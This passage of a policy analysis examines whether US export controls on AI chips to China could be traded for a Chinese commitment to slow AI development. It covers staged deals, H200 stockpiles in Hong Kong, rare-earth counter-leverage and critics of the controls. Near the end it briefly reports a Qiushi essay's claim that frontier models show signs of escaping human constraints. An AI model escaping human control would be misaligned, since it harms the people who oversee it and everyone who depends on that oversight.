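BIS (2026) said the rule's purpose was to prevent circumvention, and did not mention talks with China on AI. Its press release also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually credit others with writing their regulations. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department issued the rule, had argued for softer controls than Bessent, Greer and much of the council's staff wanted. Commerce may have used the wording to disown the rule, or its rivals may have wanted credit for it.

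Bessent played down the split after Shenzhen, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". That can't have reassured the hawks, who feared that Trump himself would bargain the rule away. IANS cautioned that their fears did not prove he intended to. He does not seem to have given the rule up in Shenzhen, since Bessent said the next day that remote access "has been curtailed".

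But the United States will have more opportunities to trade the controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. The interim rule is open to public comment until 19 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence. Washington could soften the rule at any of these dates and describe the change as a technical revision.

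If Trump traded the rule away in Miami, he would probably do it for a concession on trade. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than chips or AI, and that a farm deal would help Trump after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. Washington would have used up one of its most valuable forms of relief without getting any limit on AI.

An exchange of chips for AI limits has few natural supporters in the administration. Officials who want to deny China chips would dislike the sales, and those who favour sales would dislike adding a new condition to them. Bessent is best placed to propose the exchange, because he leads the AI talks with China and his department helped write the rule, but in public he has presented the talks and the rule as separate matters.

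### Why Beijing might not believe an American promise

Even if a president offered the exchange, Beijing would have to believe that the relief would last. This is a commitment problem, in which a government would gain by binding itself to a promise but has no reliable way to do it.

American officials can change chip policy very quickly. The rules of January and November 2026 both took effect on the day of publication. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to comply with the rules at the time, but officials banned the first two and later the H20. They banned the H20 with a letter and allowed it again three months later. A Chinese company that planned its data centres around legal American chips would have had to change its plans each time.

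A new president can undo even a large body of rules. Trump did this with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. That change loosened the controls, but a later president could tighten them just as easily.

Congress could also restrict chip exports. Before the Beijing summit, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, introduced a bill to block exports of the H200 and other advanced chips, according to BISI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had already objected to the H20 licences, so the opposition comes from both parties. Trump could veto such a bill, but the next president might sign it.

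Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump will leave office in January 2029, and a pacing agreement would have to last long after that to be of much value.

Unwritten promises cause trouble even sooner. When the leaders met in Busan in October 2025, each pledged to avoid steps that the other would see as a major escalation. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina, thought the main purpose of the Beijing summit was to reaffirm this pledge, but the summit did not appear to do so. When China's Commerce Ministry complained in November 2026 that the remote access rule broke the leaders' understandings, the two sides had no recent text against which to check the claim.

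Washington, by contrast, worries that China will take the chips and then abandon the agreement, because the United States can stop future sales but can't recall chips it has already delivered. If China did this after receiving 750,000 H200s, it would re-enter the race with about a quarter more compute than before. Washington therefore wants to deliver the chips only after China slows down, while Beijing wants them first.

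### Paying in instalments

In the earlier example, China gains 15 points from signing if Washington keeps its word and loses 10 if Washington doesn't, so China signs only if it thinks the chance that Washington will keep its word is at least 40%. The usual remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither party risks much at any one time.

Now divide the deal into five equal stages, and suppose China can stop as soon as Washington cheats. Each honoured stage brings China 3 points and a betrayed stage costs it 2. The worst case is that Washington cheats at once, which leaves China 2 points down. If Washington cheats at any later stage, China has already gained more than it loses. China should therefore sign whenever

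15p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 0

which means that p has to be at least 2/17, or about 0.12. A Chinese government that thought the Americans would probably cheat could still reasonably agree to try the first stage.

This works only if China keeps what it gained in the earlier stages. It would keep the chips, because Washington can't recall them. That makes relief risky for the United States but also more believable to China. But if American laboratories slowed down for a year and then raced ahead, China would lose much of the benefit of the slowdown.

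Releasing the chips in stages also limits what Washington can lose. Suppose it released the 750,000 H200s in ten batches, each after a check that China was complying. If China broke the agreement just after a delivery, that batch would have added less than 3% to its compute. Together, the earlier batches would have added more, but Washington would have received China's restraint in return.

The last stage is a weak point. China has less reason to comply once it has received the final batch of chips, and if Washington expects that, it has less reason to deliver them. The two governments can reduce this problem by not setting a last stage. Chips age quickly, so a Chinese laboratory with H200s will soon want something better, and Washington could keep selling newer chips for as long as the agreement held.

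Renting compute to China would protect the United States better than selling it chips, because a data centre operator can cut off a tenant if the agreement fails. The November rule already requires licences for large rentals, and Washington could issue them for a year at a time and renew them while China complied. But the next president could also end the rentals even if China had complied. A workable deal might therefore combine rentals with some chip sales, which would protect China if the United States broke the agreement.

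Existing licences are a poor model for this because they leave so much to officials' discretion. Rhodium Group suggested in 2025 that the White House might keep a licence requirement for the H20 and grant more or fewer licences to put pressure on Beijing. Discretion is useful for that purpose, but in a pacing agreement it would mean that China could do everything it had promised and still not get its chips. A backlog could cause this even if nobody intended it. In 2025 licence approvals at the Commerce Department stalled and tens of thousands of applications piled up, according to The Wire China.

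For its offer to be credible, Washington would have to publish in advance what China must do, who decides whether China has done it, and how many chips China would then be allowed to buy. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement gives the decision on compliance to an international agency, so that American officials who opposed the deal would not control it. Congress could go further and write the terms into law, so that a later president could not abandon them without new legislation. That would take votes from both parties, and most members of Congress who have spoken about chip sales to China have wanted fewer of them.

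None of these arrangements would let Beijing verify whether American laboratories were holding back. Beijing could count the chips as they arrived, but a secret American training run might go on for months before Beijing discovered it, and stopping at the next stage would not recover the lost time.

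## Whether China wants the chips and what it can withhold in return

Loosening the chip controls can help persuade Beijing to sign an agreement only if Beijing wants the chips. By May 2026 Washington had licensed up to about 750,000 of Nvidia's H200s for Chinese buyers, but in November the Chinese government was still keeping most of them out of the country. China can also withhold goods that the United States needs, above all rare earths, which it used in 2025 to make Washington postpone a new export control.

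### How China received the H20 and the H200

When Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about suspected hidden functions in the chip and pressed Chinese firms not to buy it. The regulators were less hostile to the more powerful H200, but the first shipments did not reach the mainland until August 2026.

In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that more Chinese companies were getting American licences but described deliveries as negligible. An American trade official said that very few chips had gone to China and Hong Kong combined, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Also in July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers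 of H200s for training models, but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report. Chinese authorities approved imports case by case and made companies keep most of their US allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

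Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

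The sales figure and the size of the stockpile are hard to reconcile. If $2.4 billion bought 600,000 chips, each cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits the reports of 10,000 each for several companies. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may therefore have been unsold, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number.

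ChinaTalk's central estimate is that 80,000 H200s would add about 3% to the compute that Chinese firms can use. The Hong Kong stockpile would add about 21%.

### Why Beijing holds them back

Chinese companies want the chips. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The scale of smuggling and remote access is further evidence of demand.

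Beijing could ease the chip shortage by letting in the chips from Hong Kong, but so far it has chosen not to. High prices in China therefore partly reflect Beijing's own import limits, and they are a poor measure of what it would concede to get the American controls lifted.

Beijing is probably not indifferent to American chips. It decided which companies could have 10,000 of them and threatened countermeasures when Washington restricted remote access in November, and an indifferent government would have little reason to do either.

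Protecting Chinese chipmakers is a better explanation. Beijing allows H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and favours domestic processors for inference. Huawei already has more Chinese orders than it can fill, so imports would take few sales from it today, but they could take more later, because developers who build their systems around Nvidia's software have less reason to switch. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology must have strengthened this concern. Beijing also has reason to fear that Washington will cut off the supply again.

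The reluctance could also be a bargaining tactic. A buyer who seems eager gets worse terms, and Beijing may hope that Washington will offer a better chip or lift other controls. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong would suit this tactic, since Beijing can let them in quickly once it gets what it wants. The first deliveries came about five weeks before Xi's September visit to Washington, although the domestic shortage could explain that timing just as well.

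The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Evidence to look for | Indifference | Protection of chipmakers | Bargaining posture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggling and remote access | Beijing makes no effort to preserve either | Beijing tolerates them while Chinese chips are scarce | Beijing tolerates them until it gets a better offer |
| Requests in negotiations | None about chips | Memory and chipmaking machines | Better finished chips, or whatever is worth most |
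| Response to an offer of better chips | Few approvals | Approvals only where Chinese chips fall short | Large approvals once the terms are good |

Beijing's requests are better evidence of what the Chinese government wants than smuggling and remote access, which mainly reflect demand from companies. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. That request fits well with a policy of protecting domestic chipmakers, since foreign memory would help Huawei make more chips, while H200s compete with them. It could also have been an opening bid. Protection probably explains most of Beijing's reluctance to approve H200s, and bargaining may explain some of the timing. An offer of Blackwell chips would be a good test, because if Beijing had only been holding out for something better, it would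 approve them in large numbers.

### The relief Beijing would value most

If protection is the main motive, Washington would get little in return for offering more H200s. High-bandwidth memory would probably be worth more to Beijing. According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 2026 chips average about 0.6 H100-equivalents each. If Chinese factories could make the processors, foreign memory for another million chips would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents a year, as much as the Hong Kong stockpile. The memory would also increase Huawei's sales.

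Memory suits a staged deal because Huawei needs a steady supply. Washington could allow a set amount of exports each quarter and stop them if China broke the agreement. Chinese companies might stockpile some of the memory, as they did before the December 2024 controls, so the quarterly amounts would have to stay close to what Huawei could use.

Remote access to chips would help Chinese companies sooner, and licensing these rentals again would not flood the Chinese market with Nvidia hardware. But Beijing would still depend on American permission for that access.

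Chipmaking machines would be worth most to Beijing in the long run, since a factory can keep using them for years after a deal collapses. Washington should be slow to offer them for the same reason. Once China can make enough good chips for itself, controls on finished chips no longer give the United States much leverage.

### The rare-earth controls

Rare earths are the best-known form of counter-leverage, meaning what China can withhold or threaten in return. Manufacturers use these 17 metals in semiconductors, engines, missiles and other products. China does 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the refining, according to International Energy Agency estimates cited by The Wire China. The refining share matters more, because a mine elsewhere is little help if its ore has to go to China for processing.

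In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them.

The licence requirement quickly caused shortages. Exporters submitted hundreds of applications, and two months of severe restrictions disrupted the car, robotics and defence industries, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. On 11 June, after two days of talks in London, American and Chinese officials agreed on a trade framework. Trump said it committed Beijing to resume exports.

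The dispute escalated again in late September, when Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced much broader controls, which also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Foreign companies would need Beijing's approval to export their own products if Chinese-origin materials made up 0.1% or more of the products' value (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). This requirement was China's counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule. Baskaran (2025) judged that the controls strengthened Beijing's position before Trump and Xi met, in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, published the day they were announced.

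In the truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan on 30 October, Washington suspended the ownership rule and lowered some tariffs. In return, China paused its October controls but kept its April licence requirement in force. UTS argued that China had won tariff relief by pausing restrictions that had not yet taken effect, while keeping those that were already working. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) concluded that China's rare-earth restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls.

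In November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension of the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remained in place (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The short extensions let Beijing reconsider both suspensions within weeks of the November chip rule.

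### What the United States received after the truce

American imports from China of the rare-earth compounds and metals covered by the April controls remained about 75% below their earlier level, averaging 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, compared with 76.8 before the restrictions. IANS took these figures from a CSIS analysis dated 10 November 2026, which Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) attributes to Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin.

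Chinese trade data support the earlier baseline and show how irregular the supply has been. China shipped the United States 792 tonnes of these products between May 2024 and February 2025, or 79 a month, according to Silverado (2026), a Washington think tank. In the same ten months a year later, it shipped 56 tonnes in total. The CSIS average of 19.3 tonnes a month implies about 212 tonnes over the 11 months from November 2025, so at least 156 tonnes must have arrived after February if the two datasets cover the same products. Yet Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) shows that exports to the United States fell to zero in May. Manufacturers can't plan around the monthly average if they may get nothing for several weeks.

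The 75% figure does not apply to finished magnets, which the United States imports in much larger quantities. Chinese magnet shipments to the United States fell by 22% in the year to April 2026, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) put August shipments at 512 tonnes, 13% less than a year earlier. Small quantities of a compound can still matter a great deal. A shortage of yttrium, one of the controlled rare earths, forced some aerospace suppliers to pause production, according to a Reuters report cited by Silverado.

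Lower demand is unlikely to explain the whole decline. European imports rebounded, while American imports never returned to their 2024 level (CSIS, *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*). The trade policy monitor Global Trade Alert suggested that China might be punishing the United States for starting the trade war. Trade Representative Greer told the Senate in July that supplies were inadequate (Seth 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). The September summit made no progress on the restrictions (Fulco, *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*). In November, Greer and Treasury Secretary Bessent were still urging China to carry out the Busan terms (Acharya and Lawder 2026, *US urges China to meet rare earths commitments ahead of Trump-Xi meetings*).

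### Whether the two dependencies block a deal

China's own leverage has limited the pressure from the chip controls but not eliminated it. The threat of a mineral shortage helped persuade Washington to suspend the ownership rule, and it may have helped China regain access to the H20. It has not made Washington lift its controls on the best chips, memory or chipmaking machines, and it did not prevent the November rule on remote access.

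Rare earths have one advantage over chips as a weapon because a shortage does damage sooner. A factory that runs out of yttrium stops within weeks, whereas a shortage of chips slows AI development over years. In a confrontation, Washington would probably face demands from its own manufacturers before Beijing saw much effect on Chinese AI. That would tempt an American president to trade away chip controls for quick relief from a mineral shortage.

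Both countries are using the truce to become less dependent on each other (Caixin Global, *Malaysia Becomes a Lynchpin in US-Led Effort to Break China's Grip*, 2025). Baskaran argues in *China's rare earth clampdown backfired* that China's restrictions have sped up international cooperation that could eventually weaken its hold on the industry. But CSIS expects new capacity to take years, and Beijing imposed controls on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials between 2023 and 2026 (Teer, *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, 2026). China's counter-leverage will therefore probably last through any negotiations in the next few years.

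A mineral cutoff could even make a pacing agreement easier to reach. In the earlier example, racing under the chip controls is worth 60 to the United States and the agreement is worth 55, so Washington refuses unless it fears the technology. Suppose that a cutoff would reduce the value of racing to 54 and that the agreement would restore normal supplies. Washington would then prefer the agreement even if it saw no danger in AI.

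Beijing could also use minerals to help enforce the agreement, by cutting off supplies if American laboratories secretly raced ahead. That threat would give Washington another reason to comply, provided that Beijing could detect the cheating.

The greater risk is still that the two countries trade chips for minerals and leave AI out. If both lifted their restrictions in the example, racing would be worth 50 to each, and China would refuse a pacing agreement worth 45. Washington could avoid this by settling the mineral dispute with concessions on tariffs and the ownership rule, as it largely did in Busan, and saving concessions on memory and remote access for an AI agreement.

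## Whether pressure hardens Chinese opposition to an agreement

Saving concessions on memory and remote access for an AI agreement makes sense only if Beijing will still be willing to consider one. Critics of the chip controls think the pressure makes Beijing less willing. Their objection often combines three separate claims: controls may speed up Chinese self-reliance, strengthen officials who regard AI safety as a way to hold China back, and weaken Beijing's belief in American promises.

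### What each claim predicts

China's no-deal outcome improves as the country becomes more self-reliant. In the earlier example, that outcome is worth 30 under the controls, and signing is worth 32.5 if Beijing puts p, the chance that Washington keeps its word, at 0.5. If Chinese chipmaking adds one point a year to the no-deal outcome, Beijing will prefer the agreement for another two and a half years. If the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking enough to double that yearly gain, Beijing will prefer it for only 15 months.

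If this claim is right, Chinese spending on chipmaking and purchases of Chinese chips should have grown faster after October 2022 than before, especially for the goods Washington restricted. The claim is wrong if the earlier trend continued, or if the controls, by withholding machines and memory, reduced Chinese chip production more than the extra effort increased it.

The claim about officials is that export controls make it easier for people in Beijing to argue that safety is a pretext for containment, because the country proposing limits on AI is also withholding chips. An agreement then looks worse to China even if Washington honours it. If the value of an honoured deal fell from 45 to 35, China would need p to be at least 0.67 instead of 0.4, and if it fell below 30, China would not sign at all. If the claim is right, we would expect Chinese officials to cite the controls when they turn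 down safety proposals, and Chinese warnings about AI to become quieter as the controls tighten.

Distrust lowers p directly. If the controls cause that distrust, Beijing should back away from talks after each new American rule and become more forthcoming when Washington eases one. If Beijing acts the same whether Washington tightens or eases the rules, the controls probably don't determine its trust. This claim is the hardest to test, because a government that trusts Washington no less than before may still complain loudly to get better terms.

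### Critics inside AI safety

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI at least as capable as humans. In the EA Forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024), dismayed commenters asked whether their own movement had contributed to the proposal. One called export controls "a declaration of hostility" and thought they were enough to start an arms race. The commenter reasoned that controls separate the US and Chinese economies, which leaves both with less to lose and more to gain from a race, and concluded that anyone who backs the controls must find an arms race acceptable.

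Another participant thought this went too far but had also expected the controls to make a race worse. That participant was troubled that effective altruists celebrated the controls as a policy success, and saw this as one reason to expect their future AI policy work to do more harm than good.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) found little sign that the Chinese state was racing. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on getting industries to use AI and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The government had also made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state programme would need. So more than three years of controls had not started the race that the commenter predicted, at least on the Chinese government's part.

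The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But American developers, who aren't short of chips, want the same thing, so this doesn't show that export controls caused Zhipu's ambition.

In May 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the Trump administration's chip policy in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*. He wrote that Washington was determined to lose the race in the name of winning it, and that anyone who put winning first should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, found this pair of claims bizarre and saw in it a common mistake in the AI safety community, where people who fear a race end up giving advice on how to win it. Mowshowitz's advice was conditional, so he could give it without wanting a race. A Chinese reader might still conclude that American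 safety advocates want the United States to win.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that Americans had never agreed on what the controls were for. "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, she said, so a policy that hurt China could win support without a clear goal. If Washington has no agreed purpose for the controls, Beijing can't know what would persuade it to lift them, which makes an offer of relief harder to trust.

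Zilan Qian objects to calling export controls "AI safety". *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her essay, summarises her case. She says American researchers tell Chinese acquaintances about their work on export controls and assume they will approve, since everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe. She argues that these researchers damage the cause of AI safety in China by treating the two subjects as one.

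The reply's author supports the controls but agrees that they hamper engagement with China, in some cases unnecessarily. The author thinks controls and engagement can both continue because different people work on them. The US government and the think tank RAND work on controls, while groups such as the American evaluator METR and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI work on engagement. Some of that engagement succeeded while the controls were in force. The author also calls it condescending to assume that Chinese companies would take no precautions without Western encouragement.

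This division of labour works for research exchanges but can't work for a pacing agreement, because the government that restricts the chips would also have to sign it. As a compromise, the author proposed restricting chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to American chips through the cloud, with some monitoring for dangerous work. Washington did nearly the opposite in 2026, when it licensed H200 sales and then restricted remote access.

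### Critics outside it

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) gives one of the fullest statements of the objection. Its author is probably the technology analyst Paul Triolo. Earlier that year, he and the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin had argued that nobody can win an AI arms race. The essay traces the controls partly to AI safety researchers who saw computing power as a means of governing AI. They first worried about misuse by anyone, but in 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China. The author thinks they never properly considered how this would affect US–China relations.

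The essay's central claim is that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to do so, because no rules can work worldwide without China. One practical obstacle is that Washington has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. The author also fears that the controls raise the risk of war. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

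The strong form of the central claim, that China would not cooperate under export controls, has proved wrong. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, with the controls still in force. China had also cooperated to some extent in February 2025, when it presented a new network of AI safety organisations at a closed meeting in Paris that the Cairo Review's author attended. The weaker claim that the two governments would have got further without the controls could still be true, but it can't be tested directly.

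In *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China* (2023), Jacob Davis, a writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin, blamed the controls on longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's distant future. A forum post about the article discussed the difficulty this creates for effective altruists, who want both safe AI and peace between the great powers. Even if Davis exaggerates, his accusation matters for the claim about Chinese officials, because some of the people who warn about AI did help to design or promote the chip controls, and a Chinese official who links the two has some basis for doing so.

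Graylin has since turned to a different argument. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser hold that U.S. export controls can't stop the spread of advanced AI. If they are right, Washington gains little from the controls in return for whatever trust it loses by imposing them.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, make the argument about trust clearer by comparing AI to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag, but joining the hunt makes sense only if they expect the others to join too. It is therefore stable for everyone to cooperate or for no one to, and which happens depends on what the hunters expect of each other. Babic and Wong think that mistrust between the United States and China could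 lead each to overestimate the threat from the other, or to use AI recklessly in a conflict.

If Babic and Wong are right that the race is a stag hunt, pressure is the wrong tool, because both governments already prefer cooperation and lack only confidence in each other. This matches the earlier example if Beijing fears the race. If Beijing doesn't fear it, China would rather race even if it trusted Washington completely, and the problem is no longer a stag hunt. Babic and Wong justify their choice of game by arguing that one country's use of a model doesn't use it up. That is true of the commercial benefits, but a military advantage is worth having only if the other country lacks it.

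### Self-reliance before and after October 2022

China wanted its own chip industry long before Washington restricted exports of AI chips. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for developing the industry. Later that year the government created a chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan. The *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 set a target of 70% domestic supply for core components and key materials by 2025. In 2017 the State Council added the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer.

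China's later plans came after American pressure had begun. In 2018 Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers for about three months, and in 2019 it blacklisted Huawei. China set up a second Big Fund of about 204 billion yuan in October 2019, and its five-year plan of March 2021 made technological self-reliance a strategic support for national development. Both predate the October 2022 controls, but we can't tell from them what Beijing would have done if Washington had left Chinese companies alone. The documents of 2014 and 2015 are better evidence for that.

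Defenders of the controls are right that Beijing would have sought self-reliance without them. A government can want self-reliance without facing an embargo. In August 2022, when the worry was global disruption, the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act to support domestic chipmaking, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

But the critics' claim is about how quickly China becomes self-reliant, not whether it wants to. The third Big Fund, set up in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, 69% more than the second, which had been 47% larger than the first. State funding therefore grew somewhat faster after October 2022, though three funds are too few to establish a trend.

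The change in customers was probably more important than the money. As long as Chinese AI companies could buy good American chips, they had little reason to struggle with unfamiliar Chinese ones, whatever the government planned. Nvidia designed three chips in succession for China because companies there wanted to buy them. The controls took away the better product, and Huawei now has more orders at home than it can fill.

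Yet the same controls limit what Huawei can make. It depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and its output is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. According to an article in the Cairo Review, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less admits that the controls accelerated Chinese progress in AI. They have probably accelerated China's effort to make chips and have certainly increased demand for Chinese chips. It is much less clear that they have increased the number of chips Chinese factories can produce, which is what would improve China's no-deal outcome.

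Beijing kept most H200 chips out of China after Washington allowed their export, which fits both sides of this dispute. Defenders of the controls can say that Beijing pursues self-reliance whatever Washington does, while critics can say that Beijing decided because of the controls never to depend on American chips again. In either case, Washington can no longer expect to slow Chinese chipmaking much by easing controls on finished chips.

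### Safety proposals as containment

The clearest Chinese statement of this suspicion appeared in September 2026, when American technology leaders were calling for a slowdown and officials were rejecting a moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said the companies wanted to stop competitors from narrowing the gap. He expected no company to slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

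Qi supported this reading by pointing to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for slower progress, stronger chip controls and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese companies in the same letter. Some Western analysts also worried about combining safety with containment. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wrote that Anthropic's warning deserved attention but should not become cover for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

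The article shows that some people in China make the containment argument and that chip controls help them make it. It doesn't show that the argument persuades those who set policy. Qi quoted one industry analyst and two trade researchers, none of whom speaks for the government. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder, saying that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper sound global governance of AI. Ma's reasoning also barely depends on the controls. He argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone to slow down, and he could have argued this even without limits on what Nvidia could sell to China.

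In the summer of 2025, the China scholar Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". At one meeting, a Chinese supporter of safety rules said this made things very hard for people in China who advocated guardrails, according to Transformer. The remark is close to what the critics predict. But it is one person's account of one moment, and the complaint was about American language, which Washington could change without loosening its export controls.

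China may also be reluctant to slow AI development for reasons unrelated to containment. Transformer reports that Chinese policymakers tend to treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that few share the American belief that whoever builds AGI first wins everything. The scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that heavy spending on AI has so far done little for productivity outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Someone who doubts that AI will be very powerful has little reason to stop developing it, whether or not there are chip controls.

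### A warning during the fifth year of controls

Chinese concern about AI had become more prominent by late 2026, which suggests that the controls were not silencing it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in September Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers had described.

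On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) on its website, signed "Qing Yuan". Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

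The same essay contains an official version of the critics' argument. Qing complained that "individual countries" had repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls and treated AI far too broadly as a matter of national security. According to Qing, this had steadily eroded trust between the great powers and stalled cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Qing suggested starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust through projects with visible results.

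The essay weakens the claim that pressure stops Chinese officials from taking AI risk seriously. It gives weaker support to the claim that pressure reduces trust, because a party journal has good reason to blame American policy for stalled cooperation even if the policy isn't the cause. The complaint at least shows what Chinese negotiators are likely to say. The essay calls for human control and safety "red lines", but it doesn't endorse a pacing agreement or ask anyone to slow down. jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

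The essay appeared earlier on the day Washington announced its rule on remote access, so it can't be a response to that rule. On 27 November, 11 days later, Qiushi's website published a shorter version, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which repeated the warning about human survival but left out the passage on export controls. The omission probably means little, because the shorter version reproduced only the opening of the essay and linked to the rest. The repeated warning is more significant, because it shows that the journal was still willing to promote it after the new restrictions.

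### What Beijing does after a new restriction

China has linked the controls to AI talks since the talks began. At the first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, China's delegation took a stern position on American restrictions against Chinese AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. But China still attended, and six months later Xi and Biden reached the Lima accord on nuclear weapons.

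The rule on remote access is the best test so far, because Chinese officials commented shortly before and after it. On 13 November 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether American moves to block Chinese companies from using computing power abroad would violate the trade truce. According to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said China opposed the abuse of export controls and that both countries should carry out what their leaders had agreed. She did not say the restrictions would break the truce.

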